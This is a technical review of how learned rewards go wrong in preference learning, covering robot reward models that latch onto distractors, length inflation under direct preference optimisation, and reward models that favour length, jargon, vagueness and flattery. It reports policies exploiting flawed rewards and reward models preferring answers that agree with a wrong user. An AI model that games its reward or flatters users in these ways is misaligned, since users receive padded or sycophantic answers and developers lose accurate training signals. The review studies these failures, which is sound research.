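The same paper also tests Lunar Lander, where the true reward increases as the craft's distance from the landing point, speed and tilt approach zero. The reward model trained on the largest dataset had a held-out accuracy of 94.3%, but the policy trained with it had a true return of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward. The true reward's peaks at zero resemble the peak in Feeding, but these results do not show whether they caused the failure.

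### Extrapolation or mistaken features

Tien and colleagues conclude that training a policy on a misidentified reward drives it outside the reward model's data, where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low. They support this partly with EPIC distance, which measures how much two reward functions differ while ignoring differences that do not affect the best policy. A large reward network's distance from the true reward was 0.210 on the training behaviour and 0.707 on the policy's behaviour. A smaller network's distances were 0.233 and 0.598, so the larger network was more accurate on the training behaviour but less accurate on the policy's behaviour.

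The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the training data, and used it to estimate how far apart the two were. Noisy labels raised the estimate from 4.7 to 13.2 in Feeding, but lowered it slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7, in Reacher with the largest dataset. A T-REX policy must also behave differently from its demonstrations to outperform the best of them, so distance from the data is not by itself a sign of failure.

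The three tasks combine extrapolation and mistaken features in different proportions. In Reacher, the reward model gave a small weight to a distractor, an input that should have had none, and extrapolation turned that weight into a large reward. Removing the distractors prevents this because the model no longer has a mistaken weight for extrapolation to magnify.

In Feeding, the learned reward used a relevant input but had the wrong shape, so removing distractors did not help. This is the strongest case for blaming extrapolation, but the data did include some positions behind the mouth, and the network may have got the reward wrong there by giving those few examples too little weight. Larger reward networks did better on Feeding with the largest dataset, and in one comparison where the network received all the relevant variables, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The data therefore probably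 contained at least some of the evidence needed to learn the peak.

In Itch Scratching, the reward network's main problem was that it did not learn to detect a successful scratch, which requires contact far enough from the previous contact point, without too much force. The network had all the necessary measurements but did not learn to combine them. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched successfully. As in Feeding, the learned reward also rose with a signed difference when it should have depended on distance.

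When the food information was hidden from the network, the EPIC distance was already 0.684 on the training behaviour, compared with 0.165 when the network had that information, so this failure was not extrapolation either.

A preliminary test by Tien and colleagues suggests that adding comparisons of the policy's recent behaviour is not always enough to correct a reward model. In each round, they took 10 recordings from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original ones, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, accuracy on comparisons was still high and the policy still performed poorly. The test does not rule out missing coverage as the cause, because each update can expose new errors.

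### Later work on reward confusion

Researchers have since built tasks to isolate the problem Tien and colleagues found, calling it reward confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses a small grid world where an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal, calm water therefore predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

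With the standard method, the reward model learned the goal in some training runs and the calm water in others, depending on the random seed. In a version with lava to avoid, the average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. When Chen and colleagues chose which recordings to compare by how much each would reduce the model's uncertainty, the average rose to 17.7 and the standard deviation fell to 2.0. They say the statistical evidence for their method is not particularly strong.

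In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer a simulated robot that handles the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training and blue in the test. Accuracy fell from 98% to 54% for models given measurements of the scene, and from 83% to 17% for models given images. Accuracy far below the 50% expected by chance means the image models were mostly choosing by colour.

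Only the combination of size and colour was new in the test. The cubes were no larger or redder than those in training, so this failure differs from a reward that keeps rising with one attribute. Even a network that handled larger amounts of each attribute perfectly could fail the test if it had learned the wrong attribute.

Hwang and colleagues added a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction among the network's features, and training constrains the preference to depend on differences along that direction. With images and four tasks, a model trained with reasons reached 96% accuracy on the recoloured picking task, compared with 53% for a model trained on the same tasks without them. In the version with measurements, raising the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task only slightly improved models without this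 constraint.

Other kinds of feedback can leave the same ambiguity. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot had to learn a feature related to a laptop from corrections to its movements. None of the models learned that the laptop itself mattered, and all of them assigned high values near the starting positions of the laptop and a cup. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for such gaps before training the policy, by identifying which features the demonstrations leave unclear and requesting new demonstrations that target them. In a simulated task where an arm carries a coffee cup across a cluttered table, the additional demonstrations improved the learned reward.

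## Response length in direct preference optimisation

In the robot experiments, researchers first trained a reward model and then trained a policy on its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines the two steps by training a language model directly on the comparisons. Its best-documented side effect is longer answers. After DPO, some language models write answers about twice as long as those in their preference data, even though the preferred answers were barely longer than the rejected ones.

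### How a policy becomes its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective, with the weight of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty now written as β instead of τ. The penalty keeps the policy close to a reference, which is normally the same language model before preference training, after it has learned to imitate good answers. For a reward r(x, y), where y is an answer to prompt x, the best policy is

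π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it is very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B is then

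−log σ( β log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)) ).

The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), which is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable.

With β = 0.1, predicting that people choose A 73% of the time requires a reward difference of 1, so the two log-ratios must differ by 10. Training could achieve this by making A about 22,000 times as probable and leaving B unchanged. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If A has 40 tokens, each would only have to become 28% more probable on average.

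For a pair of answers A and B in the preference data, the loss depends only on how probable A is relative to B. A policy that gives them 40% and 10% has the same loss as one that gives them 4% and 1%, but the second policy gives 95% of its probability to other answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) proves that under certain conditions infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to answers outside the data.

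In one experiment, a small network was trained to choose paths through a tree, using three demonstrations and one comparison. DPO moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data, and the amounts varied between runs. All the paths had the same length, so the experiment cannot show whether DPO favours longer answers.

### Twice the length of the data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect on two public datasets, Anthropic's collection of conversations with an assistant and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The last column of the table divides the difference in mean length by the typical standard deviation of the lengths.

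| Dataset | Preferred answers, mean tokens (SD) | Rejected answers, mean tokens (SD) | Difference in tokens | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 79.6 (74.0) | 75.7 (73.3) | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 (13.9) | 35.2 (13.4) | 2.7 | 0.20 |

These standard deviations include differences between prompts, since some questions need longer answers than others. Within pairs of answers to the same prompt, the preference for longer answers could be more consistent than it appears from the last column.

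Park and colleagues trained the language model Pythia 2.8B on each dataset with β set to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. The answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and were longer when β was smaller. For summaries, a doubled average is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean length of preferred answers, where the data have few examples. For dialogue, it is only about 1.1 standard deviations above, because the dialogue data contain many long answers.

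A small difference in the labels can cause a large change in the policy when β is small. Suppose the lengths of preferred and rejected summaries follow bell curves of equal width, and people's choices depend only on length. The Bradley-Terry reward then rises linearly with length, by about 0.0145 points per token. The best policy for this reward increases the average length by the difference between the two means divided by β. The means differ by 2.7 tokens, so with β = 0.1 the average rises by 27 tokens, from about 38 to 65. With β = 0.05 it rises by 54 tokens, and with β = 0.5 by about 5.

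The labels and a weak penalty could therefore explain much of the doubling, without any preference for length beyond the one in the data. However, the calculation assumes that the straight line continues to lengths that few comparisons cover. Under the same bell curve, only about 3% of preferred summaries have more than 65 tokens. If people's liking for length peaked at 50 tokens, these data would contain little evidence of it. The formula is less reliable for dialogue, where the lengths are far from a bell curve (the median preferred answer has 57 tokens and the mean is 80).

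Park and colleagues also trained Phi-2, a model of similar size, on UltraFeedback, in which a GPT model ranked answers from several language models. Phi-2's average answer length on a benchmark did not double as it does in some models, but rose by about 9%, from 252 before DPO to 276 afterwards.

### Taking length out of the loss

To control length, Park and colleagues subtract α|y| from the reward in the original objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α sets the size of the penalty. The same derivation then gives the loss

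−log σ( β log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)) + α|A| − α|B| ).

Although α is a penalty, the term α|A| has a plus sign because it raises the loss's predicted probability that people chose the longer answer. The policy therefore has less to learn from pairs in which the longer answer won. For example, if α = 0.01 and the policy still equals the reference, a chosen answer that is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one already has a predicted probability of 55%, so the gradient for that pair has a weight of 0.45. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.55.

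With α at 0.01 for dialogue and 0.05 for summaries, answers were on average only slightly longer than the reference model's. Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the data. For a given β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so matching the standard policy's win rate with shorter ones is a good result.

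Park and colleagues report larger gains, of up to 15–20%, when comparing policies with similar answer lengths. The standard policies had β = 0.5, while the regularised ones had smaller values and had moved further from the reference. The gains therefore reflect both the regularisation and the smaller β. They show that a policy can move far from the reference and improve without writing longer answers.

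On dialogue with β = 0.1, standard DPO nearly doubled the answer length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked then, but length and divergence kept growing. The regularised policy kept improving over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, about half the length and less than 40% of the divergence.

Controlling length does not prevent overoptimisation, however. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024, using Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, that the win rate of length-regularised policies still rose and then fell as they moved further from the reference model. DPO can therefore overoptimise qualities other than length.

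### Implicit reward and length on the model's own answers

Park and colleagues argue that the extra length comes from extrapolation, because the implicit reward has little length bias within its training distribution but a strong one outside it. They calculated this reward for answers in the dataset and for answers that the trained policy generated. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the policy's own answers.

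Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper extends this analysis to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the Reddit summaries. For each model and checkpoint, they sampled answers to held-out prompts and fitted

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = γ|y| + error,

where γ is the increase in the log-ratio per token. They plot R², the share of the variation that length accounts for, but do not list the values. R² was clearly higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It was also higher at every size when the policy had a smaller KL budget, meaning it stayed closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a limited budget relies more on simple features such as length.

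The regression as printed has no intercept, so the fitted line must pass through the origin. If the researchers fitted it that way and measured R² relative to zero instead of the mean, as is common for such regressions, R² could be high simply because most of the log-ratios are positive.

### Why the reward can rise with length anyway

On a policy's own answers, the log-ratio tends to grow with length even if the policy has no preference for longer answers. At any point in an answer, the policy picks the next token v with probability π(v), and that token adds log(π(v)/π_ref(v)) to the total. The average addition is

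Σ_v π(v) log(π(v) / π_ref(v)),

which is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models agree exactly. Tokens that the policy favours more than the reference add to the total, and the policy picks those tokens more often. If the average divergence per token is k, an answer of T tokens has a log-ratio of about kT and an implicit reward of about βkT.

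For example, suppose the model can use either a plain word or a technical one at every position. The reference uses the plain word half the time, and DPO raises this to 70%. Training doesn't affect when an answer stops, so the policy's answers are no longer than the reference's. On the policy's own answers, each word adds an average of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 to the log-ratio. The log-ratio therefore averages 8.2 for a 100-word answer and 1.6 for a 20-word answer.

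Length would also explain a good deal of the variance. R² would be about 19% if the answers' lengths had the same mean and standard deviation as those of the preferred Reddit summaries, and about 75% if they matched those of the preferred dialogue answers, which vary much more. Park and colleagues' range of 30–46% lies between these figures, so a policy with no preference for length could produce an R² of that size.

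The drift is negative on answers sampled from the reference. In the example, the reference picks each kind of word half the time, so each word adds an average of 0.5 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.5 ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.087. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) use this to explain why the implicit rewards of preferred answers often fall during training. The reference has usually been trained to imitate those answers, so their average log-ratio is approximately minus a KL divergence.

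The drift could also explain why reward and length are uncorrelated on the dataset. If the dataset answers resemble the reference model's own, the drift lowers their reward as length increases, which could hide a real preference for length. A reward that stays flat with length on the dataset but rises with length on the policy's answers is therefore weak evidence that the preference for length changes outside the data.

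Park and colleagues' regularised models fit this explanation. With a strong length penalty, the models' implicit reward fell with length on the dataset, as intended. But on answers the models generated themselves, the implicit reward rose with length for every model. Faulty extrapolation could also produce this pattern, but the drift would produce it even if the models extrapolated correctly.

The drift could also explain the difference between model sizes. All else being equal, R² increases with the divergence per token, and the smallest Pythia model moved furthest from the reference under the same β. But the drift alone would give policies with smaller KL budgets a lower R², and Rafailov and colleagues found a higher one. That result somewhat supports their hypothesis about simple features, unless the spread of answer lengths also changed with the budget.

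Another problem is that these regressions pool answers to different prompts. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the implicit reward of every answer to that prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. Differences in implicit reward between prompts therefore do not come from the comparisons alone, and these differences could strengthen or weaken the correlation with length.

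The drift argument concerns only averages, and the reward need not rise steadily with length. If training mainly changed how answers begin, later tokens would add little to the log-ratio. The argument doesn't affect the finding that answers doubled in length, because Park and colleagues measured length by counting tokens.

A better test would subtract the KL divergence at each token from the log-ratio before comparing the result with length. In the example with plain and technical words, this would remove the trend. If a policy had instead learned to stop half as often at each token, an upward trend would remain. Researchers could also score a third model's long and short answers to the same prompt, since the drift's direction is guaranteed only on the policy's or the reference's own answers.

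### When the drift has practical effects

The drift does not itself encourage a DPO policy to write longer answers, because the objective subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward, which exactly cancels the implicit reward for every answer. But the drift can affect which answer is chosen if a developer uses the implicit reward alone to choose between answers.

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) took language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. They used the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards as the chosen and rejected answers for another round of DPO. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, although lengths in the original preference data were almost balanced.

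Differences between prompts cannot explain this gap, because both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt. The drift and a learned preference for length could both contribute, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Chen and colleagues attribute the bias to human annotators who favour longer answers, but this explanation fits poorly with their own training data, which is nearly balanced for length.

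Subtracting a penalty of 0.023 points per character brought the average length difference to −21 characters. The table shows how the penalty affected the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after a round of training on these pairs alone. Before this round, the win rate was 12.7%.

| Penalty per character | Average answer length | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 13.3% |
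| 0.023 | 2,109 | 18.9% |
| 0.046 | 876 | 14.4% |

The implicit reward still contained useful information about quality. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, it agreed with GPT-4o's choices 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. If GPT-4o also favours longer answers, some of this agreement may come from length.

No published reply to the two regression studies appears to make the KL argument. The closest is *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which also traces part of the length problem to the sum over tokens. Its argument concerns the training pairs, where DPO overestimates the chosen answer's reward if that answer is much longer than the rejected one, because its log-ratio has more terms, and underestimates the reward if the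 answer is shorter.

Summing log-ratios over tokens favours longer answers only if the average log-ratio per token is positive. At 0.02 per token, a 60-token answer totals 1.2 and a 30-token answer totals 0.6, so the longer one scores higher. At −0.02, the totals are −1.2 and −0.6, so the shorter one scores higher. Log-ratios on the training answers often become negative during DPO, so the sum can also give longer answers lower scores.

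Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, samples the same number of tokens from both answers and sums the log-ratios of only those tokens. They report that it greatly reduced answer length and improved results by 5–12% over DPO in tests with three models of 2.8 to 13 billion parameters.

### Results on newer models

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes length bias among the model properties that variants of DPO address. No one appears to have repeated the regressions on newer models with a correction for the drift. Recent papers instead test ways to control length, with mixed results.

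*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied Park and colleagues' loss and a simpler length penalty to a model trained with several rounds of DPO. Both shortened the model's answers only to a limited extent. The paper's own method, which keeps the mix of preferred qualities stable from round to round, shortened them more.

*BA-DPO* (2026) tested several methods on MultiPref, a human-annotated dataset, using models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. DPO lengthened the answers at both sizes. Park and colleagues' loss removed 77–89% of the increase, but the policy's implicit reward then favoured the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length. SamPO's length increases were 38% larger than standard DPO's at one size and 7% larger at the other, contrary to Lu and colleagues' results. According to the paper, MultiPref has no correct length, since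 the longer answer is sometimes better. Token counts therefore measure how much a policy's answer length has changed, but not whether the new length is right.

Limiting length can also make answers worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers became shorter, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. The experiment did not use DPO, although the paper's theory also covers implicit rewards.

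Another approach is to divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses this average with β = 5, which gives a 50-token answer the same reward as the usual sum with β = 0.1. Averaging removes most of the drift because the average log-ratio on a policy's own answers no longer grows in proportion to length. According to the report, it removes the bias from differences in length.

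Two answers can have the same average reward per token even when their probabilities have changed by very different amounts. With β = 5, a reward of 0.5 means an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token. A 20-token answer with that reward is about 7 times as probable as under the reference model, while a 100-token answer is about 22,000 times as probable. Both have the same reward in the loss, so training can still favour longer answers even though the reward is averaged over length.

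## Length, jargon and vagueness in separately trained reward models

An explicit reward model gives a whole answer one score, which avoids the drift in summed log-ratios that complicates the study of length in direct preference optimisation. Researchers can plot the score against an answer's length, or add jargon or flattery to the answer and see whether the score rises. Several groups have found that reward models give these attributes more weight than people do. But answers with these attributes often win in the preference data too, so a high score for long answers is not in itself evidence of faulty extrapolation.

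### Copied, amplified and extrapolated bias

Suppose the labels favour the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A reward model has copied this bias if, on answers like those in the data, it gives the longer answer an average 60% chance of being preferred. It has amplified the bias if that average is higher, say 75%. It has extrapolated the bias if its score keeps rising at lengths that few comparisons cover and where people would prefer a shorter answer.

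The Bradley-Terry loss encourages the model to copy the preference in the labels, because fitting it matches the average prediction to the labels' rate, as with the straight line in the calculated example. Something else must therefore cause amplification. The model may have inherited a preference from pretraining, or it may score longer responses higher because length goes with some other quality in the training pairs but not in the test pairs.

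Most studies count how often a reward model scores one answer above another instead of averaging its predicted probabilities, and this can make a bias copied from the preference data look amplified. If people prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, a reward model reproduces that rate exactly by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. But it then scores the longer answer higher every time, so counting choices gives 100%. Even this small difference decides the outcome when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several answers, because that method uses only their order. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting policy depends on the size of the difference as well as the order.

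### Length in the labels and in the scores

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models and policies based on Llama 7B on three public datasets: WebGPT (answers to open questions), Stack (technical answers from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (conversations). The correlations in the table were computed within sets of eight answers to the same prompt and then averaged, so differences in score between prompts do not affect them.

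| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human annotators | Upvotes | Prompts asking for better or worse answers |
| Labels favouring the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Same, after balancing lengths | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Held-out accuracy, before / after balancing | 61.5% / 52.6% | 70% / 61.9% | 80% / 73.1% |
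| Mean answer length in the data, tokens | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Policy's mean length, before / after training | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |

The labels favour longer answers only mildly, while the rewards follow length closely, but these figures measure different things. A reward of 0.001 points per token would have a correlation of 1 with length, yet 100 extra tokens would raise a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. A high correlation can mean that the model has learned little besides length, and the WebGPT model's accuracy of 61.5% suggests that it had not learned much.

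Balancing the preference data by length tests the role of the labels more directly. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until, for each length difference, the shorter answer was preferred about as often as the longer one. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation between length and reward disappeared. The WebGPT result is hard to interpret because accuracy fell almost to chance. On Stack, the model still ranked 62% of pairs correctly. The policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, and a simulated judge preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time.

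On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. Balancing removes the link between length and the labels, but not between length and other qualities the labels favour. If helpful answers contain more detail, and detailed answers in new samples tend to be longer, a model that rewards detail will also score longer answers higher.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked how much higher the model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one in each training pair. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero. Where it was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in the great majority of pairs the model got wrong. This is better evidence that the model amplified the preference for length than a count of its choices, because a model that had copied a 56% preference for longer answers would score them only slightly higher for their length.

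Longer answers accounted for much of the policies' gain in reward. The researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain came from higher rewards at the same length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit.

Policies trained with a reward based only on length did about as well as policies trained with the learned rewards. The length reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks at a target L of between 120 and 250 tokens. Language models simulating human annotators compared each policy with the starting policy. The length-only policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while the policies trained with learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%. Because the length reward falls for outputs longer than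 L, the experiment does not support rewarding length without limit.

Extra length alone was not enough. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced longer WebGPT answers than the length formula did, but they won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy pushed the trained policy towards more descriptive text, because repetitive padding would have moved it further away.

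### The curve that length traces

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve relating reward to answer length. Unlike a correlation, such a curve can show whether the reward rises steadily, levels off or turns down as answers get longer. They trained reward models based on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 30,000 of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. They then trained a second network, with about 6,400 parameters, to produce from each answer's length alone a number that correlated as strongly as possible with the reward.

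The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens noticeably and in some cases falls slightly. Because a correlation ignores scale, the curve has no units of reward, so it shows where the slope changes but not how much reward an extra token adds.

This counts against a reward that grows linearly without limit, but a reward can flatten and still be monotone. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and by 0.001 points after that. An answer of 300 tokens still outscores an equally good one of 100 tokens by 0.2 points, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring answer will get the longer one. In reinforcement learning, if the starting policy's answer lengths follow a bell curve, the best policy's average length rises by the variance of those lengths times the slope, divided by β. With a mean of 300 tokens, a standard deviation of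 50 and β = 0.1, the flatter slope adds 25 tokens, while the steeper one would add 250. Flattening therefore reduces the increase in length, but only a score that falls with length would penalize longer answers.

The bend also doesn't test extrapolation. Preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data average about 80 tokens, so 100 tokens is well within the range the data covers. People may care less about extra length once an answer is long enough, in which case the network has learned the curve from their labels. Zhao and colleagues do not plot the labels' win rates against length, which would show whether the labels follow the same curve. Few answers are very long, so the slight fall at the longest lengths is the least certain part of the curve.

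Like the regressions on implicit rewards, the curve pools answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues show how much this can matter by testing a correction from Huang and colleagues (2025), which also fits a smooth curve to reward and length. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length in five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

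Zhao and colleagues report how accurate their models are when the labels favour the longer answer and when they favour the shorter one, so we can calculate how often each model picks the longer answer. The plain Qwen model, for example, ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly when the label favoured the longer answer (58% of pairs) and 56.9% when it favoured the shorter one (42%). It therefore picked the longer answer in 0.58 × 0.807 + 0.42 × 0.431, or 65%, of all pairs.

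| Share of pairs in which the longer answer wins | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| According to the labels | 58% | 58% |
| Plain reward model | 65% | 69% |
| Reward model after correction | 57% | 54% |

The plain models exceed the labels by 7 and 11 points. They could be amplifying the bias in the labels, but counting choices can produce a gap of this size even if the models only copied it.

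To correct the reward models, the researchers continued training with an extra loss term that penalises correlation between the reward and the fitted curve. They alternated updates to the reward model and the curve's network, so the curve could adapt to the remaining length bias. After correction, the answers that the Gemma model picked as the best of eight averaged 123 tokens, down from 179, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 62.9% to 66.7%. For Qwen, average length fell from 148 to 125 tokens and the win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%.

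Replacing the small network with a straight line lowered the Qwen model's win rate by less than a point, to 71.7%. A polynomial lowered it to 67.1% and produced longer answers than no correction did. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the ideal correlation between reward and length is zero, since people often like the detail in longer answers.

### Newer models that penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They used a set of school mathematics problems, each with three answers: a correct one averaging about 171 words, an incorrect one averaging about 184, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging about 477. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is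 the short version or the wordy one.

None of the five models passed. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small Transformer, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models instead became less accurate when the correct answer was wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

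The leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still tended to give longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench 2. The rank correlation between length and reward was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. This is compatible with the result of the mathematics test, which adds only words and keeps the question and correctness fixed. On a general benchmark, longer answers may also be better or belong to prompts with higher scores.

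Fein and colleagues found only a weak link between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. They drew 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and the absolute correlation averaged 0.10 across the five models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues had found same-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The gap is large, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the prompts and policies differ.

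Fein and colleagues then removed the bias from the hidden states. They averaged the last hidden states of the wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p associated with wordiness. Subtracting each answer's component along p turns the score of a linear reward head into

r_new = r − (p·h)(w·p).

The correction can reduce a bias in either direction. It lowers the scores of wordy answers when the head rewards wordiness (w·p is positive) and raises them when the head penalises it (w·p is negative). The correction reduced the average correlation within AlpacaEval prompts from 0.10 to 0.04, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

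Much of the length effect lies along one direction, which is consistent with a reward that is roughly linear in a learned feature. This does not show how the score behaves at lengths far above 477 words. The reversal in newer models suggests that the preference data determined the slope. If developers can curate comparisons so that a model penalizes length instead of rewarding it, the architecture alone cannot explain why longer responses score higher in other models.

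### Altering one attribute at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge answers that differed only in length, which none of the studies above did. They did the same for structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each attribute, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer them, rewrite each answer to add the attribute, and rewrite the result to remove it again. In the paper's example of jargon, a plain remark about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Both answers in a pair were rewrites, so side effects of rewriting should largely cancel.

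Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The four public reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were trained on the same Skywork collection of about 80,000 comparisons.

| Attribute added | People preferred the altered answer | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Far less often than the models | About 61% |
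| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |

The paper's averages imply that the gap for vagueness was the widest of the five. The evidence for that gap is also less independent, because the questions concerned language research and the three judges were the researchers themselves. With about 90 usable pairs per attribute, each human percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points, which is too small to explain the gaps for length and jargon.

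The appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery, which is to have GPT-4o remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers did use that instruction, the pairs for structure would not isolate formatting.

People and reward models chose the flattering answer about equally often but disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs, so similar overall rates don't show that they make the same choices. Three large language models acting as judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the flattering answer much more often, about 75 to 85% of the time. All three have since been superseded, but developers also use such models to label preference data, which can then carry the bias into a reward model.

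Another kind of flattery is agreeing with a user who is wrong. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favoured the user's answer in 24 to 63% of cases.

### How much the labels explain

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled better 54.4% of the time. They conclude that reward models may turn such mild imbalances into stronger preferences.

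The evidence suggests that the models copied people's preference for structure rather than amplifying it. The models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, and people judging those pairs chose it about as often. The rate in the training labels was lower, at 65.5%, but in ordinary pairs the structured answer may be worse in other ways, which hides how much people like structure. When the answers are otherwise equal, the same preference produces a higher rate, so a reward model that had learned the effect of structure correctly would show this increase.

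For jargon, however, the models did not amplify the preference in the data. The labels favoured it slightly, but the models chose it slightly less than half the time. People judging the rewritten pairs rejected it about four times in five. Perhaps jargon in ordinary answers accompanies expertise, which the labels favour, whereas the rewriting added only difficult words. A model that rewards the words instead of the expertise has learned the wrong feature, much as the reward models for simulated robots learned colour instead of size.

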